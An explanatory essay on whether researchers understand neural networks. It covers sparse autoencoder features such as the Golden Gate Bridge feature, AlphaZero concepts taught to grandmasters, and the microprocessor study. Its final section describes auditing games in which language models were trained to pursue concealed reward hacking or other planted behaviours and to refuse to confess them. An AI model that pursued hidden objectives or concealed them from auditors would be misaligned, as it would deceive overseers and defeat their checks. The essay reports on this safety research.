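The feature responds to mentions of the bridge in other languages, which rules out the simplest rival hypothesis, that it detects the English words "Golden Gate Bridge". Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. This feature had the highest average activation of any feature in each sentence. But an encyclopaedia's opening sentence names its subject explicitly, so the test provides little evidence about how often the feature misses less obvious references.

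Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoder on text alone, but Claude 3 Sonnet also accepts images, and the feature responded to pictures of the bridge as well. This is probably the most impressive of the four results, because images are so different from the text used to train the autoencoder. A feature that detected only words, in however many languages, would not be expected to respond to pictures. Templeton and colleagues give examples rather than a rate, however, so it is unclear how often photographs of other red bridges would also activate the feature.

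There is less evidence on indirect mentions. According to Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet for businesses that gives no figures, the feature was active when users asked about famous bridges in San Francisco or about red suspension bridges. Such cases are also hard to score. Someone who asks about the red bridge at the entrance to San Francisco Bay means the Golden Gate Bridge, so the feature should respond. Someone who asks about red suspension bridges may be thinking of the one in Lisbon. If so, a response is either a false positive or a sign that the feature's label is too narrow.

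Templeton and colleagues tested rival labels more carefully for a different feature, one that fires (has an activation above zero) on mistakes in computer code. It fired on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in Python code, but also on the same mistake in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It was not a general detector of typing errors either, because it did not fire on "rihgt" in ordinary English and did fire on correctly spelt code that divided by zero. The researchers settled on the label "a broad variety of errors in code" and added that other features probably cover further kinds of error.

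Templeton and colleagues also tested what the bridge feature does, not just what activates it, by holding it at ten times its highest observed value and asking the model questions. The model normally said it had no physical form, but with this change it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Anthropic let the public try this version for 24 hours under the name Golden Gate Claude, and it brought up the bridge in response to almost anything.

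This adds evidence that the feature can cause the model to talk about the bridge. The researchers had chosen the label from passages in which the feature was active, and it correctly predicted the effect of forcing the feature on in unrelated conversations. But ten times the maximum is far outside the range they had observed, so the result doesn't establish what the feature does at ordinary strengths. The experiment also tested only whether activating the feature is enough to make the model talk about the bridge, not whether the model needs the feature to do so.

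Templeton and colleagues also tested some other features by setting them to zero where they were naturally active. In one example, John says he wants to be alone, and the model must complete "John feels". The two features whose removal most weakened "sad" relative to "happy" were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. One of the most active features merely responded to "be" in "want to be", so a researcher who looked only at activation would have overestimated its importance.

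### Sensitivity and precision

A feature can pass tests like these and still fire mostly on inputs that don't involve the concept. Its sensitivity is the share of the concept's instances on which it fires, and its precision is the share of its firings that involve the concept.

Suppose a concept occurs in 1 of every 10,000 passages, and a feature fires on 90 per cent of those passages and on 0.1 per cent of the rest. In a million passages, the counts are roughly as follows:

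| | Feature fires | Feature is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage concerns the concept | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Passage concerns something else | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |

Sensitivity = 90/100 = 90 per cent.

Precision = 90/(90 + 1,000) = about 8 per cent.

A researcher who tested the feature on passages about the concept would see it fire on nine in ten of them, and one who tested it on other passages would see it fire on only one in 1,000. Both might reasonably think the label was good. But other passages are so much more numerous that more than nine in ten firings would have nothing to do with the concept. To reach a precision of 90 per cent at the same sensitivity, the feature could fire on only about one in 100,000 of the other passages.

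Templeton and colleagues measured precision, which they call specificity. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of the bridge feature on a scale from 0, for irrelevant text, to 3, for text the label clearly describes. The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. Weaker ones included some on references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

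*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, objects that the median text on which the feature is active is irrelevant by Anthropic's own ratings. The post compares the feature's label to calling water "the drowning liquid", a name that fits only in extreme cases.

Templeton and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They argue that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and they found that rounding small ones down to zero can improve precision without making the rebuilt activations much worse. A commenter on the post replied that small activations still matter when tracing a circuit, because later parts of the network may use them. The critic suggested hiding everything below about half the maximum. At that threshold, "Golden Gate Bridge" seems a fair name for the feature, but raising the threshold can only lower sensitivity. Templeton and colleagues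 had trouble measuring sensitivity because it is hard to collect texts about a concept without favouring the obvious ones.

Neither side in this exchange defined what makes a text about the Golden Gate Bridge. Both used the same four-point scale, which allows for text that is "only loosely related", and they disagreed about which activations should count.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest autoencoder. They estimate that an autoencoder would need about a billion active features to have a separate one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The network may not need a separate feature for every concept, since it could represent New York City by combining "large non-capital city" and "in New York state". The number of features for a topic also depends on the size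 of the autoencoder. The smallest had one for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven.

### A feature that misses "short"

Sensitivity is hard to measure because people can disagree about what a text is about. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by studying the first letters of words, where the correct answer is never in doubt. Most of the tests used Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, and the sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind had published for it.

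One feature looked like a detector of words that start with S. It scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and sensitivity. Yet it did not fire on "short", even though the model can identify that word's first letter. A different feature fired instead, one that responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms. Removing this second feature weakened the model's preference for the answer S far more than removing any other. But when Chanin and colleagues first took the "starts with S" direction out of it, removing what was left had no significant effect. The feature for "short" had therefore absorbed the information about the first letter.

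The penalty on active features causes absorption. Whenever "short" appears, "starts with S" is also true, so the autoencoder can use one feature that combines them instead of two. Chanin and colleagues proved for a simple case that absorption lowers the training loss. They also reproduced it with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with a more general one, the feature for the general one stopped firing in exactly those cases.

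Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested. Changing the autoencoder's size or the strength of the penalty did not eliminate it. For someone who wants to use a feature as an alarm, absorption is worse than occasional random misses, because the passages that activate the feature don't show where the gaps are. The bridge feature could have such gaps too. If the autoencoder also had a feature for the bridge's toll plaza, the general bridge feature might not activate on passages about the plaza, and nobody would notice by reading its strongest activations.

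### Different seeds and untrained networks

The random numbers from which an autoencoder starts, fixed by its "seed", also affect which features it finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on a small language model, Pythia 160M, using different seeds but the same data in the same order. They paired up the features to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a similarity of at least 0.7 in both halves of the autoencoder, where 1 means identical. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. When they trained nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared 30 per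 cent of their features.

Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the feature matched to it in the other autoencoder fired on characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the second autoencoder would have missed the first concept without knowing it. The LessWrong post reports a rough indication of the same problem in Claude 3 Sonnet. Of 22 safety-related features listed for Anthropic's smallest autoencoder, the critic could find only 7 in the list for the largest. A commenter replied that the lists were probably incomplete and bet that a search would turn up more.

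Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the network "truly" uses. That seems right, but their figures may understate how likely the bridge feature is to reappear across seeds. Autoencoders of the type Anthropic used agreed more across seeds, and earlier studies had found an overlap of more than 90 per cent for smaller ones of this type on GPT-2, an older model. But overlap fell as the autoencoders grew, and Anthropic's were far larger.

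*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial defence. In their experiments, the features that reappear across seeds account for most of the autoencoder's ability to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features contribute little individually and respond mainly to rare surface patterns in the text. Groups of them also tend to cover the same small region of the activations, though each autoencoder divides the region differently. On this view, the region is a property of the network, but how it is divided into features depends partly on the seed.

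A more basic control uses a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing. Its activations still depend on the words it receives, so an autoencoder can find regularities in them and people can name those regularities. One common way to grade a name is to have a language model describe the feature, then test how well the description predicts where the feature will fire. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reported that such grades fail to separate trained networks from random ones. A good grade therefore can't establish that the network learned the concept. A year later, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined whether sparse autoencoders beat random baselines.

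The bridge feature is less vulnerable to this objection than it would be if its grade were the only evidence for it. There is no reason to expect a network with random weights to respond alike to a Greek sentence about the bridge, a Korean one and a photograph of it. Amplifying one of that network's features also would not make it write fluently about being a bridge.

### Simpler detectors

An easier way to detect a known concept is to fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations that separates examples with the concept from examples without it. In the first-letter experiments, no autoencoder had features that performed as well as the probes. However, Chanin and colleagues tested both on held-out words from the same vocabulary, and a probe may rely on accidental properties of its examples that don't hold for other data.

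Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined that possibility in 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests absent from the training examples. Ordinary linear probes did well even on these, while probes limited to a few autoencoder features did worse, most clearly on the unfamiliar requests. The team published this as a negative result and made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. The result is awkward for the method because one would hope that a feature standing for a general concept would carry over to new cases better than a quick statistical fit.

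Templeton and colleagues had reported the opposite in a different situation. They built probes for a few concepts from the same handful of examples they had used to find the features. They could not interpret these probes from the passages that activated them most. Adding a probe's direction to the activations usually did not change the model's behaviour as expected, even where amplifying the feature did. They acknowledge that this applies when examples are scarce and doesn't make probes useless in general. The two findings are compatible, since DeepMind was testing detection and had many labelled requests.

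The other argument for autoencoders is that a probe can only find a concept somebody thought of. Templeton and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for a simple representation of which squares held black and white pieces, but the network represented pieces as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. Templeton and colleagues argue that an autoencoder would not have started from the wrong assumption. They also cite a 2024 report by Robert Aizi in which sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 features of an Othello board, so an autoencoder might still have missed the right representation.

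### Starting from what the model is about to say

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool that finds concepts by their effect on a model's output. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) describes the lens as measuring how activations affect what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. The lens then identifies the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize".

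Gurnee and colleagues also make a claim about how the network is organised, which Dehaene and Naccache (2026) summarise in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* as the discovery that the model can report part of its activity, located in a band of middle layers. The finding is compared with a theory of the brain in which a small share of processing becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning while the rest stays automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) connects the reportable activity with what neuroscientists and philosophers call "consciously accessible" activity. Accepting the labels the lens produces doesn't require taking a position on whether the comparison with consciousness holds.

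The labels differ mainly in when causal evidence is used. Templeton and colleagues found a feature, named it after the text that activated it, and then had to check whether it influenced the output, whereas the Jacobian lens uses influence on the output to find the concept. That should make it harder to mistake a regularity in the activations for something the network uses. But an average over many contexts can still be wrong about a particular passage, so the new labels need their own figures for sensitivity and precision. The method is also aimed at concepts the model could put into words, and a network may rely on others that are never close to appearing in its output.

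## Chess concepts that AlphaZero taught to grandmasters

A chess program produces no text, so researchers can't identify its concepts from the words it is about to output. If it plays better than any person, some of its concepts may have no name in any language. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. The players studied a few examples of each concept, without being told what it was, and then chose moves in positions they had not seen.

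AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network assigns a probability to each move and estimates who will win. The search uses these numbers to explore possible continuations and choose a line of play. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games, but McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, recovered many human chess concepts from the network's activations. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts in AlphaZero that people don't already have.

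### From rejected moves to concepts

Schut's doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), describes where the search for concepts began. AlphaZero played 1,308 games against itself from varied openings. The researchers then compared two versions of the program from late in its training. The stronger one was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, so it would be expected to score about 61 per cent against the weaker one. They kept 3,974 positions in which the two versions chose different moves and the stronger one rated the outcomes differently. Both versions already played better than any person, so the differences between them could plausibly reveal something people didn't know.

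For each position, the researchers compared the line AlphaZero chose with lines it had explored and rejected. Like Templeton and colleagues, they assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations. If AlphaZero chose a line because of some concept, the direction v for that concept should satisfy, at every step,

v · (activations on the chosen line) ≥ v · (activations on the rejected line).

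If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Suppose the network had only three activations, with values 4, 1 and 2 on the chosen line and 1, 1 and 3 on the rejected one. A direction that uses only the first activation passes, because 4 is greater than 1. One that uses only the third fails, because 2 is less than 3. Each further rejected line rules out more directions. From those left, the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which usually means that most of them are zero. A direction of all zeros would satisfy the inequality as printed, so in practice the calculation must also include some minimum gap or size. The researchers ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

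The researchers tested the method on concepts that people had labelled. In one late layer, the inequalities held in 99 per cent of held-out cases for the presence of particular pieces and 92 per cent for a set of strategic themes, but only 76 per cent for concepts taken from Stockfish, another chess program. Strengthening the direction for a strategic theme also made AlphaZero's network solve more puzzles on that theme. These results are good evidence that the method can find concepts the network uses, although they come from known concepts, not the new ones.

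### Filters for teachable and new concepts

Many of the directions found this way applied to only one position or matched something players already knew. To filter out those that applied to only one position, Schut and colleagues tried to teach each concept to another network. They defined a concept as a "unit of knowledge" and counted it as knowledge only if a learner could use it on a new task. The learner was an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but whose best move matched the final version's in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions that exemplified the concept. The researchers trained it to imitate the final version on some of those positions and tested it on others.

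With a small set of well-chosen examples, a learner reached a level that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary training. A comparison group trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. The teachability filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

To test whether a concept was new, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, then broke each set's activations down into basic patterns. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games rebuilt its direction more accurately than the same number of patterns from human games, for every number they tried. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the earlier filter, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

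A concept can pass the novelty filter and still be familiar to a grandmaster, because human games show only the moves people played, and strong players know many ideas that they rarely play. The filter makes it more likely that a concept is new, but the players' attempts at the puzzles are a more direct check.

### Testing the players

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) thank them by name in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study. The published scores are anonymous. Three players worked on three concepts each, and the fourth worked on four.

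For each concept, a player first chose moves in four positions, then saw the same positions again with the continuation AlphaZero preferred, and finally chose moves in four new positions. Schut and colleagues randomly assigned positions to the first or last phase and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. They say that each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, which seems to include the repeats in the middle phase.

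| Player | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(For the fourth player, the published gain is 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16 rather than 7 of 15.) Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2.

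In one puzzle, the grandmaster made the natural move of developing a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn on h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn on h6 weakens the shelter of Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and keep the better position, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6.

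The player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before teaching and two of the four new ones afterwards. In one of those two, the right move was with a bishop, forcing a black rook onto a passive square. In the other, Black had to prevent a pawn advance. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces and restrict the opponent's. They warn that this description may be incomplete and concede that it is "perhaps not immediately clear" what the examples have in common.

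Teaching the concept did not require a definition. The experiment used the direction in the activations to select positions and AlphaZero's moves as the answers. The players learned from sets of puzzles on one theme, as chess students often do, but were not told the theme. The last positions were new, so memorising AlphaZero's earlier moves would not have helped. The experiment therefore tests understanding in the ability account's sense, the ability to apply a concept to held-out cases. Its result can be right or wrong whether or not anyone ever puts the concept into words.

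### Other explanations for the improvement

The study was small, with four players and about a hundred answers. Scores rose for eight concepts, fell for two and stayed the same for three. If teaching had no effect and each change was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises in about one in 18 such studies. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But that standard error is too small to match their own counts. Given those counts and a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.32, which puts the gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. The results support little more than a proof of concept, which is how Schut and colleagues describe the study.

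Random assignment prevents the researchers from putting the easier puzzles last on purpose, but it doesn't make small batches equally difficult. If four of the eight puzzles for a concept are easy, one phase will get at least three of the easy ones about half the time. These differences should even out over many concepts, but there were only 13.

The study also had no control group of grandmasters who solved both batches without seeing AlphaZero's lines in between, or after seeing its lines for unrelated concepts. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice with an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, or from learning to distrust natural moves and look for strange ones. Schut acknowledges that there was no baseline on an untaught concept, and replies that such players already work extensively with chess programs. That makes a general improvement less likely, but the earlier experiment with networks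 suggests it does happen for some learners, because networks taught with examples of one concept also got better at random positions.

The scoring is also rough. On another concept, about valuing space over a lost pawn, one player found AlphaZero's first move before teaching but missed an important queen move that followed, and the answer still counted as correct. After teaching, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move in a new position because of a reply that AlphaZero rated as bad for the opponent. Other players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which counted as wrong.

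It is unclear whose concept the players learned. The player in the bishop example praised the move to g5 because the pawn on h6 makes one of Black's plans worse and gives White's own pawns something to attack. Schut and colleagues identify the queen sacrifice as the novel part. Both reasons lead to the same move, so a few positions can't show which one a player will use in later positions. Wittgenstein described the same difficulty with a pupil who has to continue a series of numbers. It is also possible that neither reason matches the direction in the network.

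Schut suggests that a player's idea may not need to match the network's concept exactly if the aim is to advance human understanding. That is surely right for chess players, who can benefit from a useful idea whatever its source. An exact match matters more to someone who wants to claim that people now understand AlphaZero. That person could use the direction to find positions where the player's idea and the network's concept recommend different moves, and see which move the player chooses.

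### Learning to predict a classifier

An older and much larger experiment had the comparison groups that the chess study lacked. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online and asked them to predict the output of image classifiers. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some participants also saw heat maps with the five examples, highlighting the parts of each image that most influenced the classifier's answer, while others saw none. A third group saw maps that marked conspicuous parts of the image without using the classifier, in case any added picture made people pay more attention. Nobody saw a map during the tests, because it might have given the answer away.

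Colin and colleagues measured the benefit much like the explanation utility described earlier, but they divided the accuracy with heat maps by the accuracy without them instead of subtracting. They tested six heat-map methods on three tasks. In the first, a classifier meant to distinguish huskies from wolves relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Averaged over the rounds, people who had learned with the best method correctly predicted 82 per cent of the classifier's answers, against 62 per cent for people without maps, a utility of 1.34. In the second, the classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and the best methods had a utility of 1.13. In the third, the classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and no method helped.

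The people without heat maps also improved on the leaves, from 70 per cent in the first round to 79 per cent in the last. They had learned from the examples, or just from practice. If the study had compared only the early and late scores of people with heat maps, this gain would have looked like an effect of the maps. Some of the grandmasters' improvement may have the same cause, but nobody can say how much.

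Colin and colleagues also separated predicting the classifier from knowing the right answer. They chose the dog and fox images so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, which meant that anyone who simply named the animal correctly would have scored 50 per cent. The chess study counted AlphaZero's move as the right answer, so a grandmaster who had become better at chess in general would have scored better even without any insight into AlphaZero.

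The experiment casts doubt on judging explanations without testing them on users. Researchers often measure a heat map's faithfulness by removing the parts it highlights and checking how far the classifier's confidence falls. The methods that did best on this measure were not the most useful to people, and on the two tasks where maps helped, some of these methods were among the least useful. Colin and colleagues suspect that heat maps fail on similar classes because they show where to look but not what to look for. If a map highlights an ear, for example, people can't tell whether its length or its shape made the difference.

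AlphaZero's lines of play contain more of this missing information because they show what a move leads to, which may be why these lines helped with much harder material. But the newer study also had far better learners, who could spend a long time on each position, whereas the online participants finished in five to eight minutes. The two results therefore don't show which kind of explanation is better. Together, they suggest that a larger chess study should use separate groups and include some positions in which AlphaZero makes mistakes.

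### What philosophers ask of someone who understands

Philosophers who connect understanding with ability usually require more than correct predictions. According to Alison Hills, someone who understands why something is so can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can also draw the conclusion when given the reason and supply the reason when given the conclusion, and can do both in a similar case where the reason and conclusion are slightly different.

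The chess study scored only a version of one of these abilities, reaching the right conclusion in a similar case. The players' comments give some evidence about the others. One player, for example, followed AlphaZero's line and explained in his or her own words what was clever about the bishop move. But nobody scored these comments. A player who had merely learned to pick the quietest move might have done well on the final puzzles without being able to give any reason for the moves, and by Hills's list would not understand them.

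By Henk de Regt's criterion, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. A physicist who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can see that heating it in a closed container will raise the pressure, before working out by how much. The closest equivalent in chess is seeing, without searching through the continuations as AlphaZero does, that a pawn on h6 will leave the king exposed. Grandmasters routinely do this, but they also calculate, and the scores don't show which they did. A time limit of a few seconds per position would favour players who could see the idea without calculating.

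James Woodward's account of explanation adds questions about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, the queen sacrifice works with Black's pawn on h6 and loses without it. A player who has grasped the idea should sacrifice the queen only when the pawn is there, while a player who has only learned that AlphaZero tends to give up its queen will make the losing sacrifice too. The researchers did not test the players on such pairs of positions, but they suggest a similar exercise in which players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies.

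Kareem Khalifa is the best-known critic of the idea that understanding is more than knowing explanations. He argues that when philosophers describe special abilities involved in understanding, they mostly repeat what they already knew about explanation. On his view, people understand something better as they know more of the correct explanations and how these fit together, and as that knowledge comes closer to what scientists gain by comparing rival explanations. By this standard, a grandmaster's choice of the right moves is at most a sign of understanding. A player who cannot say why the bishop should go to g5, and has not compared that reason with others, understands the move poorly, no matter how many similar puzzles the player solves.

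Hills can answer that a person may know the explanation and still lack the ability. A beginner could read that the bishop move provokes a weakness, correctly believe it because a grandmaster says so, and still have no idea what to do in the next position. Khalifa can reply that the beginner knows only one thin explanation, and that someone who knew how it connects to others would also know what to do next. This reply seems reasonable, but it brings the two views closer together in practice, because an examiner would have to test for the richer knowledge by asking about new positions and changed circumstances. Khalifa's view also requires reasons, which the chess study could have checked by scoring the players' comments against AlphaZero's lines.

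### New words for a machine's concepts

A new concept is hard to explain in one's own words because, as Schut and colleagues point out, those words already refer to familiar ideas, so any description will sound like old concepts. To relate AlphaZero's concepts to familiar ones, they measured which human-labelled concepts tended to appear in the same positions. The concept in the bishop example was linked to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. Schut compares this to explaining the Dutch word "gezellig" through English words such as "cosiness", "fun" and "warmth". But 29 per cent of all possible links between concepts were present in her analysis, so a list of related concepts narrows the meaning only a little.

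Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose that people and machines should share new words. Kim also worked on the AlphaZero study. A new word could refer either to a machine's concept that people want to learn or to a human concept that they want to teach a machine. It should be specific enough to be informative and general enough to reuse. As a demonstration, they added a word to a language model's vocabulary and trained its representation so that people could use the word to control the length of the model's answers.

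Chess players already name concepts they need to discuss. English-speaking players took the word "zugzwang" from German for a situation in which any move makes a player's position worse, and they learn to recognise it from examples as much as from the definition. Naming a concept from AlphaZero would let grandmasters point it out to each other and argue about doubtful cases. The name alone would not help anybody find the right move, and it could hide a disagreement if two players used it for different ideas. Researchers could check for this by having players who learned the word separately sort the same new positions by whether the concept applies, then comparing their answers with each other and with the direction in AlphaZero's activations that represents the concept.

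## A hidden objective planted in a language model

Nobody could check whether the grandmasters had learned the concepts AlphaZero uses, because nobody had an independent account of those concepts. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing their methods on a system whose workings somebody already knows. The system can be a machine that people designed, or a network that one group trains to behave in a particular way and another group investigates without knowing what the first group did.

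### A microprocessor studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers had photographed the chip through a microscope and reconstructed its wiring accurately enough for a computer to simulate all 3,510 of its switching transistors. Jonas and Kording ran three video games on the simulated chip (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and analysed its activity with standard neuroscience methods. They could record every transistor and change any of them, which nobody can do with the cells of a human brain.

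Jonas and Kording also knew what a good answer would look like, because computer science students learn how such a processor works. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for instance by adding the contents of two small stores called registers. A circuit called an adder does the sum, using logic gates that each consist of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording could therefore see how close each method came to this explanation.

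In one experiment they disabled each transistor in turn, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each of the three games still got as far as drawing its first picture. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. A further 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Those 186 do small parts of general operations such as addition, but someone who didn't know the chip might conclude that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

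A "Donkey Kong transistor" would get the maximum score on two of the measures described earlier. Disabling it lowers the Donkey Kong score from 1 to 0 and doesn't affect the other games, so its necessity is 1 − 0/1 = 1 and its specificity is 1/(1 + 0) = 1. It would fail the sufficiency test because no single transistor can run a game. Jonas and Kording also doubt that the label would hold for further games, which is what the test with held-out cases checks.

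The other methods produced equally tidy results. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, as cells in the visual system might, but the five that Jonas and Kording illustrate have no direct role in setting the brightness. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which collects results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but knowing about them does little to explain how the chip computes.

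Jonas and Kording suggest several reasons for the failure. Each game uses many operations at once, so stopping a game reveals little about any one of them. Disabling a transistor would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single calculation. The methods also had no way to represent parts made of smaller parts. Nobody was looking for an adder, although someone who suspected the chip had one could have searched for it. These are limits of the methods as Jonas and Kording used them, on a chip that was only starting up its games. A patient investigator with better experiments might have got much further.

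They did not need a strict definition of understanding to recognise the failure. They mention some possible tests, such as whether a person can repair a broken system or replace a part with an artificial one. A list of 186 transistors would not help anyone do either. Mostly they compared the results with what engineering students already know.

### Four teams and one objective

Nobody has a designer's manual for a trained network, but researchers can plant an objective in one and so know that part of its design. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), where they trained a language model to pursue a concealed form of reward hacking. Companies train language models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the weights to raise the scores, and a model that reward-hacks pursues high scores even where the scoring is mistaken.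 Marks and colleagues planted the objective by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, on invented documents. They also trained the model to keep the objective concealed when people tried to draw it out.

Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger study of the same kind. Some of the techniques Marks and colleagues used need no access to the network's internals. A language model normally writes the assistant's side of a conversation, but researchers can make it write the user's next message instead. The training in secrecy may cover only what the assistant writes, in which case the user message it writes can reveal the objective. Researchers can also have the model continue a piece of plain text outside any conversation.

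*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, praises the game but points out a weakness. The investigators received training data, a small fraction of which consisted of the obviously suspicious documents used to plant the objective. Some solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search, in which a team learned the objective mainly by reading about it. Developers looking for an objective that nobody intended will have no such documents to find.

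Even so, the game is a stronger test than asking whether an explanation sounds right. A reader can usually think of a plausible label for a feature, even in an untrained network, but in an auditing game a plausible answer can be plainly wrong. The teams also have to find the right hypothesis among a vast number of others, rather than judge one they are given. Because they don't know the answer, they can't steer their analysis towards it.

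Sheshadri and colleagues used a tool that shifts a model's activations in the direction that separates honest from dishonest replies. Models altered in this way often admitted to misconduct they did not engage in. On an ordinary model, where the correct answer isn't known in advance, a researcher might have reported these admissions as a discovery.

A team can win the game without knowing how the network works inside, because the teams had to identify the model's objective but not the parts of the network that produce it. On the ability account they understood something, since someone who knows the objective can predict much of the model's behaviour. But they would not necessarily have known which weights to change to remove the objective.

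### Questioning compared with reading internals

A human team can play only once with a given model, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an agent based on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, so they could repeat the game thousands of times with different tools. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For example, one version withholds information from users who might harm animals, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

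They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They also trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. In one, the model learned to imitate evasive answers. In the other, training also counted confessions as bad examples. With 14 behaviours, this made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. Another language model judged whether any of them was right.

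| What the agent could use | Share of runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus continuing many plain texts | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus writing many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus completing many half-written answers | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

With ten guesses, an agent can succeed by luck, especially when the fault is a common one such as flattery, so the differences between tools are more informative than the success rates themselves. In the three most successful set-ups, another model wrote a wide variety of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than conversation, and the agent often did not use them.

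Whether tools that read a model's internals helped the agent depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model. When they had used documents and imitation, five such tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. When they had used conversations instead of documents, the tools made almost no difference. On models whose training had treated confessions as bad examples, the agent did 3 to 4 points worse with the tools than without them.

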